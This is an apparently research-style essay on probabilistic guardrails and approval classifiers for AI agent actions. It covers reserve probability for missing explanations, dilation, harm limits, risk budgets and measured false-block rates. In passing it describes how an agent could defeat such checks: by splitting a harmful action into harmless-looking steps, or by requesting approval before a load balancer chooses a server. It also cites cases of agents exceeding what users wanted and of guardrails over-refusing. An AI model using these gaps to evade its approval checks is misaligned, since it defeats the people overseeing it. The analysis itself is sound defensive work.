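How good does the reviewer have to be? Suppose that when a missing explanation would lead to harm, she notices and stops the action with probability s, and that she lets everything else through. The chance that the action runs and causes harm is then

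(1 − r)p + ru(1 − s).

If u could be as high as 1, the script stays within the limit only if 1 − s is at most 0.451, so the reviewer has to catch at least about 55% of the dangerous cases. For the upgrade, where u is at most 0.2, catching about 22% is enough. These rates are modest, but the cases involve explanations that the guardrail's designers missed, and the reviewer may miss them too, especially if she is one of the designers.

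The reviewer also needs time. If 3% of 10,000 daily requests fall between the cutoffs and each takes ten minutes, the company needs 50 hours of review a day. Under that load s will probably fall, and a reviewer who approves everything after a glance has an s of zero. Some actions also can't wait. An agent partway through moving a database may do more damage by stopping for an hour than by continuing.

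So the guardrail needs a default for escalations that nobody answers. Refusing by default gives the same result as the upper-end rule, and approving by default gives the same result as using the lower end. The system in the 2026 LawZero paper can withhold a prediction, which Bengio and colleagues say can trigger a safe fallback policy. But that system withholds a prediction when the predicted harm is too high, whereas the guardrail here escalates when the range is too wide to settle the decision.

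### Contaminating the prior

So far, the guardrail has applied the contamination to the posterior. It uses the evidence to weight its represented explanations, then mixes in an unknown with probability r. It could instead mix the unknown into the prior and update everything together on the evidence, which seems more faithful to Bayes' rule.

The update is the one used earlier for r₀, with the catch-all's prior now called ε. L is again the probability of the evidence under the represented explanations, and x its probability if the catch-all is true. At x = 1, the reserved probability reaches its upper bound,

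r = ε / (ε + (1 − ε)L).

With this r, the interval runs from (1 − r)p, if the unlisted explanation is harmless, to (1 − r)p + r, if it means certain harm.

If ε = 0.02, L = 0.01 and p = 0.001, then (1 − ε)L is 0.0098 and r can reach 0.02/0.0298, or about 0.67. The interval is about [0.0003, 0.67]. If the guardrail contaminated the posterior with the same 0.02, the interval would be [0.00098, 0.02098]. The upper end of the first interval is about thirty times higher only because the evidence had a probability of one in a hundred.

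Almost any long record is that improbable. Suppose the server's log includes an hourly temperature reading whose last digit is equally likely to be odd or even under every represented explanation. Each reading halves L, but p stays the same because the digits have nothing to do with harm.

| Readings | L | Interval for total harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | [0.00098, 0.021] |
| 1 | 0.5 | [0.00096, 0.040] |
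| 5 | 0.031 | [0.0006, 0.40] |
| 10 | 0.00098 | [0.00005, 0.95] |
| 20 | 0.00000095 | [0.00000005, 0.99995] |

After less than a day of readings, the guardrail can rule out almost nothing, because the set of possible Qs admits every Q. That includes explanations constructed to predict exactly the digits that occurred, which nobody would take seriously. With every reading, such an explanation gains a factor of two over those on the list.

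Engineers can exclude it by limiting how much better an unlisted explanation may fit the evidence. If x is at most k times L, then r is at most εk/(εk + 1 − ε), however long the log is. With ε = 0.02, that limit is about 0.17 for k = 10 and 0.02 for k = 1. Setting k = 1 is reasonable for temperature digits, since a shared folder has no bearing on whether a reading is odd. For a month of silence, someone has to set k by judging how much better an unlisted explanation could fit, which is a form of the likelihood problem that Salmon thought intractable.

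Contaminating the posterior avoids the explosion, but only if the guardrail has a value of r that already takes the evidence into account. A random audit of past requests provides roughly such a value, because the guardrail had already processed the logs for each request, though r still needs adjusting if the present evidence fits the represented explanations unusually badly. If only a prior guess of 0.02 is available, using it unchanged as r assumes that missing explanations fit the evidence exactly as well as the represented ones do on average.

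### A margin for approximation error

More computing power reduces the predictor's approximation error, which is easy to confuse with the width of these intervals, but it doesn't narrow the intervals themselves. In the 2026 LawZero paper, Bengio and colleagues consider a trained predictor whose answers only approximate the Bayesian posterior. Suppose that for nearly all queries the answer is within δ of the posterior. Then an answer that is inside an interval by more than δ at each end shows that the posterior is inside it too (their Claim 4.18). A guardrail with C = 0.01 and δ = 0.002 would therefore approve only when the predictor's answer is below 0.008. The script, at 0.001, and the upgrade, at 0.007, both pass.

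The margin covers only the distance between the predictor and the posterior, which Bengio and colleagues say depends on computing power. It does not account for the shared folder, because the posterior itself leaves that out.

A guardrail may need both allowances. If p is known only to within 0.002, it lies between 0 and 0.003 for the script. With r = 0.02 and u between 0.005 and 0.2, the total is between 0.0001 and about 0.0069, still within the limit. By saying "nearly all queries", Bengio and colleagues accept that the predictor may be overconfident on rare queries, and a request about a forgotten server may well be one of them.

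### When evidence widens the interval

Learning that a temperature digit is even widens the interval for harm, and so does learning that it is odd, so the widening is predictable before the guardrail reads the digit. This is a well-known oddity of reasoning with sets of probabilities, which statisticians call dilation. *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) investigates the conditions under which it occurs, including cases with ε-contaminated sets.

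*Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) gives an example with two coins. The first is fair and the second could have any bias. The chance that they land the same way is exactly one half, whatever the second coin's bias, because the fair coin is equally likely to match either result. If you then see the first coin land heads, the two match only if the second also lands heads, and the probability of that could be anything from 0 to 1. The range would be the same if you had seen tails.

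Something similar can change a guardrail's decision. Suppose two servers look identical, and a load balancer will send the script to one of them at random. Engineers know only that each missing explanation makes the script harmful on exactly one of the two servers, so u is one half before the choice. With r = 0.01 and p = 0.001, the total is 0.00099 + 0.005 = 0.00599, and the guardrail approves. The guardrail is then told that the script will run on server A. Nobody knows how likely A is to be the dangerous one, so u can be anything from 0 to 1 and the total is in [0.00099, 0.01099]. Under the upper-end rule the guardrail now refuses, and it would also have refused if the load balancer had chosen B.

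Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that this conflicts with a familiar Bayesian result, proved by Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good, that free information is always worth having before a final decision. This guardrail would do better by its own standard if it never learned which server the load balancer had chosen. An agent could also exploit the flip by asking for approval before the load balancer chooses.

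How bad this is depends on what causes the widening. Dilation happens only if the set allows some dependence between the observation and the event. For the temperature digits, that dependence is an artefact of admitting every Q, and the cap on k removes it. For the two servers, the dependence is real. The chance of one half came from the load balancer's random choice and hid that nobody knew anything about A or B. Once that choice has been made, a wide interval describes the situation correctly, and it is sensible to escalate to someone who can inspect server A.

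Some researchers change the updating rule instead. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) gives dilation as one reason to look for rules that can narrow the set. The 2021 paper with the coins adds further levels of confidence above the first. Dilation can still occur at the lower levels of that model, but the first-order confidences that follow from the highest level effectively don't dilate.

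That paper also discusses a second problem, belief inertia, in which the interval fails to narrow when it should. Suppose engineers start with every possible prior for u and then see ten harmless cases. Some of those priors put so much weight on high values of u that ten cases hardly change them, so the range still covers almost all of 0 to 1. Engineers can avoid this by limiting how many past cases a prior can count for. If the limit is two, ten harmless cases narrow the range to between 0 and 2/12, or about 0.17. Engineers have to choose this limit by judgement, like the parameter in Laplace's rule.

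### Elga's argument for sharp probabilities

Elga has a more fundamental objection to intervals. He argues that a perfectly rational person always has precise probabilities, because there is no acceptable rule for acting on imprecise ones. He imagines two bets on some claim H. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. The bettor knows about both bets in advance, is offered one right after the other, and learns nothing about H in between. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so it can't be rational to turn down both.

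Nobody with a precise probability for H would refuse both bets, because Bet A is attractive if that probability is below 60% and Bet B is attractive if it is above 40%. But if the probability is an interval from 10% to 80%, Levi's rule can make each bet optional, so the bettor may refuse both. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule requires refusing both when the bettor judges each bet separately, because the worst expected result is a loss of $5 on Bet A and $7.50 on Bet B. The midpoint rule avoids this problem, but only by having people bet on an exact figure that the evidence doesn't support.

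Suppose that exactly one of two servers is live. Cleaning up an idle server saves $1,500, and cleaning up a live one costs $1,000. A guardrail that weighs gains against losses, and puts the probability that the first server is live between 10% and 80%, may refuse both requests, even though cleaning up both servers is certain to save a net $500. The obvious fix is to assess the two requests as one plan.

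However, a guardrail with a fixed harm limit would lose the $500 even with a precise probability. With C = 0.01 and a probability of 45%, it would also refuse both requests, because each has a large chance of harm. It loses the money because the limit doesn't account for what an action gains.

Several philosophers have defended intervals against Elga. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that someone with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, says that Elga hasn't shown that only precise probabilities satisfy Elga's principle, and that a slightly weaker principle is compatible with at least one kind of imprecise model, though not all of them. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*,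 proposes treating an imprecise probability as a case of vagueness, like the question of how many grains make a heap. On this view, it can be definite that the bettor should take one of the bets but indefinite which one, because every exact figure between 10% and 80% favours at least one of them.

The reply most relevant to unknown explanations is an older one, Bordley's 1993 argument that a rational person may refuse to bet on either side of a question because of what might happen in an unforeseen event. A suspicious bettor, for example, thinks an offer this good must have a catch. Elga rules this out by stipulating that the bettor knows the whole setup, but a guardrail reserves probability because its description of the setup may be incomplete. The assumption that exactly one of the two machines is live could itself be false. If there is a 2% chance of that, the plan to clean both is worth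 $490 (0.98 × $500) minus 2% of whatever the unforeseen case would cost. Refusing both is better if the unforeseen case would cost more than $24,500.

Elga's conclusion also has limits. He allows that two rational people with the same evidence may have different precise probabilities, so engineers can't use his argument to decide whether to set u at 0.05 or 0.3. A guardrail with two explanations of a server surely falls short of perfect rationality, and Elga says his argument doesn't count against Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory if the theory only describes how such agents should act.

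### Learning with sets of probabilities

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning in which hypotheses are sets of probability distributions and the learner evaluates each option by its worst case within the set. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) develops a version of it for repeated decisions. A model assigns each action a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes (any mixture of two members is also a member). In each round, the outcome may be drawn from any distribution in the set, even one chosen to hurt the learner.

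This weakens the requirement that the true explanation be on the list. A model counts as true if the environment always stays within the model's sets, so a model can describe part of the situation exactly and leave the rest open. In one of Appel and Kosoy's examples, a household robot has good probabilities for how objects move but only a set of possibilities for how people behave. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues hoped that somebody might derive bounds on harm from partial explanations, which these models resemble.

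A guardrail could adopt the constraint "whatever is going on with this machine, the script has at most a 20% chance of causing harm". This can be true even if nobody has thought of the right explanation, but it is false if the right explanation is the shared folder, which gives an 80% chance of harm. Raising the limit makes the constraint more likely to be true but less useful. At 100%, it is certain to be true but gives no information about the risk.

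Appel and Kosoy measure a learner's regret, which is how far its total reward falls short of the best reward that a true model guarantees. They prove that, in two special cases, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. They don't offer a computationally efficient algorithm.

The theory also has an updating rule that prevents the reversal with the two servers. When an observation rules out a possibility, an ordinary Bayesian drops it from the calculation, but the infra-Bayesian rule keeps the value of that possibility as a fixed offset. After the guardrail learns that the script will run on A, the calculation for the plan "approve on either server" still includes the harm that could have happened on B. If A is more likely to be dangerous, B is less likely to be by the same amount, so the total stays at 0.00599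 and the guardrail still approves the script. The drawback is that a decision about server A depends partly on harm that can no longer occur.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they present as the first working agent of this kind, for small problems with finitely many outcomes. In one experiment, an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the better lever also occasionally incurs a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to whether the world is risky or safe and plans for the worse of the two. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, which is right in some runs and badly wrong in others.

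| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

(The Bayesian agents here always choose the action with the highest expected reward. A variant that explores at random did about as badly with the wrong prior.)

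When most worlds were risky, planning for the worst avoided the disaster that a wrong prior caused, but it did no better than a correct prior. When most worlds were safe, it led to about a hundred times as much regret as the Bayesian agent's choices, but it avoided a catastrophe rate of 1.5%.

Another experiment by Aryal and colleagues, with two levers, shows how persistent this caution can be. The first lever pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities may change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second lever, because 0.4 is the better guarantee, even if the first lever repeatedly pays more. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct when an adversary might be setting the odds. They also note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would choose the second lever too, so the comparison depends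 on the Bayesian's prior.

In the trap experiment, every agent had the risky world among its hypotheses from the start. The Bayesian agent with the wrong prior was like a guardrail that has the shared folder on its list but gives it too little weight. An agent whose hypotheses left out the trap would have taken the worst case over safe worlds only and pulled the trapped lever.

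## Setting the limit when refusing has risks and approvals repeat

Whatever rule a guardrail uses for u, it ends by comparing a total with the harm limit C, which has been 0.01 so far. Engineers can work out this limit from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose that refusing an action costs K, in lost time or a missed benefit, and that harm costs L. If h is the total estimate of harm, approving the action has an expected cost of hL, and refusing it costs K. Approving is cheaper when

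h < K/L.

If harm is 100 times as bad as refusing, the limit is 0.01. The earlier figures for the clean-up script, $1,000 for a refusal and $100,000 for the damage, give the same ratio.

This is a version of Chow's rule. Chow (1957) studied machines that read characters and can reject an unclear one instead of guessing, and he gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct answers. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states as a theorem that the best policy rejects a case whenever the expected loss from answering is at least the loss from rejecting. The exact probability often doesn't matter. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the loss from rejecting is 0.2, so a machine that is more than 80% sure should answer, whether it is 88% or 96% sure.

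The formula counts K for every refusal, even when the action would have done harm. If K applies only to refusals of harmless actions, the expected cost of refusing is (1 − h)K and the limit becomes K/(K + L). With K = 1 and L = 100, this lowers the limit from 0.01 to about 0.0099. The difference hardly matters unless K and L are close.

One guardrail therefore needs different limits for different actions. *Removable Defects* (2026), a preprint that applies Chow's rule to the choice between acting and escalating, argues that the threshold is an economic quantity that has to change with the stakes. If the script could destroy data worth $1 million and a refusal still cost $1,000, its limit would be 0.001. For a request to read the server's clock, harm might cost at most $100 and a refusal $10, which gives a limit of 0.1. With r = 0.02 and u = 1, the total for the clock is about 0.02, so even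 the worst-case rule would approve it. But this assumes that the $100 ceiling holds under explanations nobody has thought of.

Harm may also be worse under a missing explanation than under a represented one. Suppose a refusal has a loss of 1, and harm has a loss of 100 under the represented explanations and 1,000 under the catch-all. For the script, the represented explanations contribute 0.98 × 0.001 × 100 = 0.098 to the expected loss, and the catch-all contributes 0.02 × 1,000 × u = 20u. These add up to 1, the loss from refusing, when u is about 0.045, a tenth of the earlier break-even rate of 0.451.

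### Counting the same worry twice

Engineers who worry about the unknown can choose a high u or a low C. If they do both for the same reason, they count the worry twice.

Suppose r is 0.005 and the engineers' best estimate of u is 0.2, so the script's total is about 0.002. To be careful, they set u to 1, which raises the total to about 0.006. Then someone else, worried about the same missing explanations, halves C to 0.005. Together the two precautions lead to a refusal, although the script would have passed with either one alone.

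Setting u to 1 and halving the limit together make the guardrail treat the catch-all as ten times as dangerous as the engineers think it is. The first change contributes a factor of five and the second a factor of two. Halving the limit also doubles the weight of the represented explanations, which nobody was worried about. And a limit of 0.005 implies that harm is 200 times as bad as a refusal, although nobody has changed their mind about how bad either one is.

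To avoid this, engineers can keep the likelihood of harm in u and its severity in C (here through L), as before. A separate reason to lower C is that the estimates may contain errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes different thresholds for different classes. A guardrail could similarly use a stricter limit for deletions if its estimates for them have often been too low. In the 2026 LawZero paper, Bengio and colleagues also set their guardrail's threshold conservatively to allow for such errors. Like the earlier margin δ, this allowance doesn't count anything twice as long as it covers only the predictor's errors.

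### When refusing is dangerous

So far K has been a fixed amount, but a refusal can also lead to harm. Suppose a hospital server that holds medication records has a security hole that attackers are already using elsewhere, and an agent asks to install the patch. Suppose also that, under the represented explanations, the patch has a 0.015 chance of causing harm, perhaps by crashing software that nurses rely on, while leaving the server unpatched until the next maintenance date has a 0.05 chance. A guardrail that compares only the patch's risk with its limit of 0.01 will refuse, even though refusing is more than three times as likely to lead to harm.

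The remedy is to estimate the harm from refusing as well. Call this total h₀. If harm costs L either way, the expected cost of refusing is K + h₀L, and the guardrail should approve when

h − h₀ < K/L.

The limit now applies to the extra harm from acting. For the patch, before any reserve, this is 0.015 − 0.05 = −0.035, so the guardrail approves. If a break-in would do more harm than a crash, the guardrail has to multiply each probability by the severity of its outcome before subtracting, which would favour the patch even more.

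An explanation that is missing from the list is missing whichever option the guardrail chooses, so the reserve belongs on both sides. Let p₀ be the known harm estimate for refusing and u₀ the unknown harm rate for refusing. Then

h − h₀ = (1 − r)(p − p₀) + r(u − u₀).

With r = 0.02, the first term for the patch is −0.0343. The catch-all might include an old medical device that works only with the unpatched software, which would make u high, or attackers who are already inside, so that every hour of delay matters, which would make u₀ high. If engineers assume that every missing explanation means certain harm from patching and none from waiting, the second term is 0.02. The extra harm is then −0.0143, which is still negative, so the guardrail approves the patch whatever the catch-all contains.

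If the guardrail assumes certain harm on both sides, the second term is zero and the unknown has almost no effect on the comparison. This amounts to Bordley's Assumption 0, that an unforeseen event is equally bad whatever one decides. Applying the worst-case rule to both options in order to be fair therefore removes the precaution.

The interval rule is less decisive when refusing also has risks. If nobody knows anything about u or u₀, their difference can be anything from −1 to 1, so the range for the extra harm is 2r wide instead of r. Suppose the script has a 0.0001 chance of harm if the guardrail refuses it, because the disk might fill up and stop some program. With p = 0.001 and r = 0.02, the extra harm is then between −0.0191 and 0.0209. Engineers can narrow this range by considering what a refusal does. It is hard to think of many explanations of the test server that would make leaving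 old files alone for a week a disaster, so a u₀ close to zero is easy to defend. With u₀ = 0, the script's break-even rate is about 0.456, almost the same as before. Engineers can't presume this for the hospital, so they have to estimate both rates.

They also have to specify what happens after a refusal. The estimate of 0.05 assumes that the server stays online and unpatched. If a technician would disconnect it from the internet within the hour, h₀ might be far lower, and the guardrail could be stricter about the patch.

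### Limiting the rise in log-odds

The guardrail in the 2026 LawZero paper also compares acting with not acting, but on another scale. The odds of harm are h/(1 − h), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Before the system releases a prediction, it estimates the log-odds of a specified harmful event if it releases the prediction and if it abstains. The rise is

ln[h/(1 − h)] − ln[h₀/(1 − h₀)].

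In Definition 5.11, Bengio and colleagues have the system withhold the prediction if the rise is at least a threshold α. The same test works for an agent's actions. A rise of 0.69 means acting doubles the odds of harm, and a rise of 2.30 means it multiplies them by ten.

They state in Remark 5.10 that this assumes abstaining is the conservative option, with nothing happening by default. They add that where abstaining carries its own risk, the threshold needs a separate analysis and an agent needs a conservative default action to fall back on. For the hospital patch, the formula gives the right answer because installing the patch lowers the log-odds of harm by about 1.24. But if the guardrail blocks a badly tested patch, the security hole stays open, and a system that can only veto actions cannot close it.

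A high starting risk also makes this guardrail more lenient in absolute terms. Let α be 1. If abstaining has a 0.0001 chance of harm, the guardrail blocks any action with a chance above about 0.00027. If abstaining has a 0.1 chance, it allows actions with a chance of up to about 0.23, which is 13 percentage points higher than abstaining. A limit on the difference would allow the same increase in the chance of harm in both cases. So a fixed limit on the rise in log-odds doesn't correspond to any fixed ratio of K to L. The log-odds limit is attractive for very rare disasters, where a tenfold increase deserves attention even if the difference is tiny.

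This scale has a strange effect on the worst-case rule. The earlier script example shows this when the known harm estimate is 0.001 for acting and 0.0001 for refusing, and the reserve is 0.02.

| How the guardrail treats the reserve | Harm if it approves | Harm if it refuses | Difference | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 2.30 |
| Certain harm on both sides | 0.02098 | 0.020098 | 0.00088 | 0.044 |
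| Certain harm on the acting side only | 0.02098 | 0.0001 | 0.0209 | 5.37 |

With α = 1, a guardrail with no reserve blocks the script, but one that assumes harm is certain on both sides approves it. Engineers would add this assumption as a precaution, but here it makes the guardrail looser.

This happens because the reserve r is much larger than p and p₀, which makes the rise roughly (p − p₀)/r, here 0.0009/0.02 = 0.045. A tenfold difference in risk almost disappears when both options start from a 2% chance of disaster, and a larger reserve shrinks it further. With the reserve on both sides, an action can have a p of up to about 0.033 and still pass, over a hundred times the maximum without a reserve. A guardrail that limits the difference doesn't have this problem, because the reserve cancels and leaves the comparison almost unchanged.

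Definition 5.11 contains no catch-all, so the loosening appears only if engineers add one. The mistake would be easy to make because the guardrail uses the same predictor for both options. If engineers build "an unknown explanation means harm" into the predictor, the assumption affects both estimates. For a relative guardrail, the cautious assumption is u = 1 and u₀ = 0. A less extreme choice is to estimate the two rates separately. With u = 0.2 and u₀ = 0.001, the rise is about 3.75, which is higher than without a reserve, as expected if the missing explanations make the script more dangerous and refusing it only slightly so.

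### One unknown explanation or a thousand

A guardrail may approve thousands of actions, and the overall chance of harm depends on whether their unknown explanations are connected. Suppose r is 0.001, u is 1, the represented explanations imply no harm, and the guardrail approves 1,000 actions.

If all 1,000 actions take place on one server, the same missing explanation may determine whether any of them causes harm. In that case, either all of them do or none does, and the chance of at least one harm is 0.001. If each action takes place on a different server with its own independent 0.001 chance of a missing explanation, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.632. The expected number of harms is one in both cases, but on the single server all 1,000 harms would occur together.

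| Servers | Actions on each | Chance of at least one harm | Expected harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.020 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.632 | 1 |

Which case is worse depends on how the losses combine. If each harm means losing one file and all files are equally valuable, the two cases are equally bad because the expected number of harms is the same. If a single harm would be a catastrophe that further harms couldn't make worse, the separate servers are over 600 times as dangerous as the shared explanation. If the company could restore a few files but not a thousand at once, the shared explanation is worse.

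Stopping after the first harm helps much more when the runs share an explanation. It reduces the expected number of harms from 1 to 0.001 on the single server, but only to 0.632 on the separate servers. Stopping works only if somebody notices the harm in time. If the deleted records belong to the billing system that reads them once a quarter, the agent may finish all 1,000 runs before anyone complains. The incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests partly shared an explanation, since a false premise about internet access affected more than one run.

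With a shared explanation, a low u also gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose u is 0.1 and each action is a separate draw if the catch-all is true. One action then causes harm with probability 0.0001. Over 1,000 actions, harm is practically certain if the catch-all is true, because 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰ is close to zero. The chance of at least one harm therefore returns to about 0.001, the probability that the catch-all is true. On the earlier reading of u, where a tenth of the missing situations are always harmful and the rest never are, the chance stays at 0.0001 however often the agent acts. We can't tell which reading is right from a base rate for single actions.

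### Limits for a whole run

A limit of 0.01 per action permits an average of ten harms in 1,000 actions. That average is not a reason to tighten the limit if the limit was derived from the losses due to harm and refusal, and those losses add up across actions. If each harm is a loss of 100 and each refusal a loss of 1, ten harms are a total loss of 1,000, the same as refusing all 1,000 actions. A separate limit for the whole run is necessary when the losses don't simply add up, for example when a single harm could ruin the company.

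Bengio and colleagues therefore use one threshold, α, for each release and another, A_safe, to limit how much the whole series may raise the log-odds of harm compared with abstaining every time. In Remark 5.28 they warn that many individually acceptable releases could combine into a larger effect. So satisfying the rule for each release doesn't guarantee that the series stays within A_safe, and designers have to check or assume that it does.

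Small increases in risk can add up to a large one over many releases. Suppose that each of 1,000 releases raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and that these increases add up. The total increase is 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and raises a 0.0001 probability of harm to about 0.69. To keep the total increase to 1, α would have to be 0.001. The increases may not simply add, and Bengio and colleagues say that anyone who deploys such a system has to establish how they combine. For a limited number of releases, they suggest a fixed allowance for each release or a running risk budget. They leave resets and changing thresholds to future work.

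With plain probabilities, a budget is simpler because the chance of at least one harm is at most the sum of the separate chances, however the actions are connected. Suppose the company accepts a 0.05 chance of any harm over the whole run. With r = 0.02 and u = 0.1, each run of the script uses 0.00298 of the budget, so the budget covers 16 runs. If u = 1 instead, each run uses 0.02098 and the budget covers only two.

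If all the runs are on the same server and share one catch-all, the second figure is far too strict. The guardrail can subtract the full reserve of 0.02 once, since that covers all the harm that could occur if the true explanation is missing from its list, and then subtract 0.00098 for each run. The budget now covers 30 runs, still with u = 1. The guardrail has to subtract a new reserve when the agent moves to another server, and may have to for a different kind of action, since r also depends on the action.

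A budget also guards against an agent that splits one dangerous action into many small ones, all of which might pass a per-action limit. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) list this among the possible attacks on their own approval system, since an adversary could spread a harmful change over several commands that each look harmless.

The drawback is that early actions can use up the budget before an important one arrives. Once it is gone, the guardrail refuses everything, including the patch on the hospital server. Subtracting only the harm an action adds compared with refusing would avoid this, because an action that lowers the risk would use none of the budget. Somebody also has to choose how long a run lasts. A budget of 0.05 that resets every day allows an average of up to 18 harms a year.

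### How often guardrails refuse harmless actions

Setting K also requires an estimate of how often a guardrail refuses unnecessarily. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier decides in place of the user whether an action may go ahead. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

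The classifier has two stages. The first is instructed to err on the side of blocking, and it flagged 8.5% of the harmless actions. The second reviews the flagged actions with step-by-step reasoning and clears most of them, including some dangerous ones. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, adding the second stage raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

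Whether the second stage is worth having depends on how much worse a miss is than a needless block and on how rare dangerous actions are. The second stage avoids about 8.1 needless blocks per 100 harmless actions and adds about 10.4 misses per 100 dangerous ones. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless block, the second stage is worth having if fewer than about 0.8% of actions are dangerous. This threshold is rough because the miss rates come from only 52 cases.

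A needless block in auto mode usually does little harm, because the agent learns the reason, tries again and, according to Anthropic, usually finds another way. But after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks the user, or ends the process if there is no user. K is then the loss from an unfinished task rather than from a retry.

Small rates per action also add up, so the rate for whole tasks can be much higher. At 0.4%, a task with 100 harmless actions has about a 33% chance of at least one needless block if the blocks are independent. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports that its auditing system at first blocked 32.9% of harmless tasks. Letting read-only calls skip the check and having a second model review flagged calls reduced this to 19.7%, on a test set of 76 tasks.

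The experiment by Wu and colleagues is closer to the shared-folder problem. They built 102 dangerous tasks in which a user asks for something ordinary, such as running a deployment tool, and the tool also deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but harmless tool code. Blocking the safe version is always a mistake, but an approver that reads only the request and the command cannot tell the two versions apart.

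| Approval system | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 15.7% |
| TS-Guard | 8.8% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 3.9% |
| Wu and colleagues' approver, without observed effects | 61.8% |
| Wu and colleagues' approver, with observed effects | 1.0% |

A guardrail that blocks few safe twins isn't necessarily a good one. TS-Guard blocked only 8.8% of them, but it also blocked only 8.8% of the harmful commands. Wu and colleagues' system first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records what it does, and shows the approver a short report. With the report, the approver blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks. When the same model had to predict the effects instead, it prevented about as much harm but still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

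This suggests that many needless refusals come from missing information, which no choice of C can supply. If an approver can't tell the twins apart, changing the limit raises or lowers its block rate for both. The result is limited because Wu and colleagues designed both the benchmark and the winning system, and they ran each task once. They ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the 3.9% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%. Their isolated copy has no network access, so it could show that a script tries to reach a live system but not what would happen there.

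The remaining refusals tend to involve actions that resemble dangerous ones. *StepGuard* (2026) examined 307 false alarms from a guardrail that checks each step, and 43.6% were harmless uses of sensitive tools. On a server, false alarms would therefore involve deletions and upgrades more often than requests to read the clock.

If a refusal sends the request to a person, needless refusals can make that person's next decision less safe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. They stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was testing its own product,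 so the gap between people and the classifier may be smaller elsewhere. But to keep the operating-system upgrade within the limit, a reviewer would have to catch about 22% of the dangerous cases, and may catch fewer after approving fifty harmless requests.

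## Testing a rule when the true explanation is missing

To test a rule for u, an experimenter has to know the true explanation and keep it off the guardrail's list. In the experiment from *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues know the true explanation but leave it on the list. Taking it off would be a small change and would make the experiment a test of the reserve.

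### The exploding bandit

A bandit is a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among levers with unknown payoffs. This one has ten levers, each with ten visible features randomly set to zero or one. A hidden string of ten zeros and ones, new in every episode, determines which features pay. A lever's average reward is the number of places where both its features and the hidden string have a one. Each reward is this average plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

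If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The most profitable levers are therefore also the most dangerous. The threshold is the average reward of the best lever in a typical episode. The paper doesn't give its value, but the set-up implies about 4.1. At that threshold, each pull of a lever with an average reward of 2 has about a 1.7% chance of causing an explosion. The chance rises to about 13% for an average reward of 3 and about 45% for 4.

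The agent starts by giving all 1,024 possible strings equal probability and updates these probabilities after every reward. It favours levers with a high expected reward but chooses with some randomness. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls. Before each pull, the guardrail removes the levers it rejects. If it rejects all ten, the episode ends.

Bengio and colleagues compared four guardrails at several harm limits, averaging the results over 10,000 episodes. One guardrail averages over the posterior, and two use the highest-product and plausible-set rules from Propositions 3.3 and 4.5. The fourth uses the hidden string to calculate the true chance of an explosion.

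| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Near zero at low limits, many at C = 0.1 | Generally higher than with averaging |
| Averaging | None at low limits, frequent at higher ones | Generally lower than with cheating |
| Plausible-set, α near 0 | Few, even at higher limits | Low, because it rejects almost everything |
| Plausible-set, middling α | Similar to averaging, sometimes more and sometimes fewer | Similar to averaging |
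| Plausible-set, α near 1 | Frequent, because it rarely rejects anything | Higher up to a point, but starts to fall at C = 0.1 |
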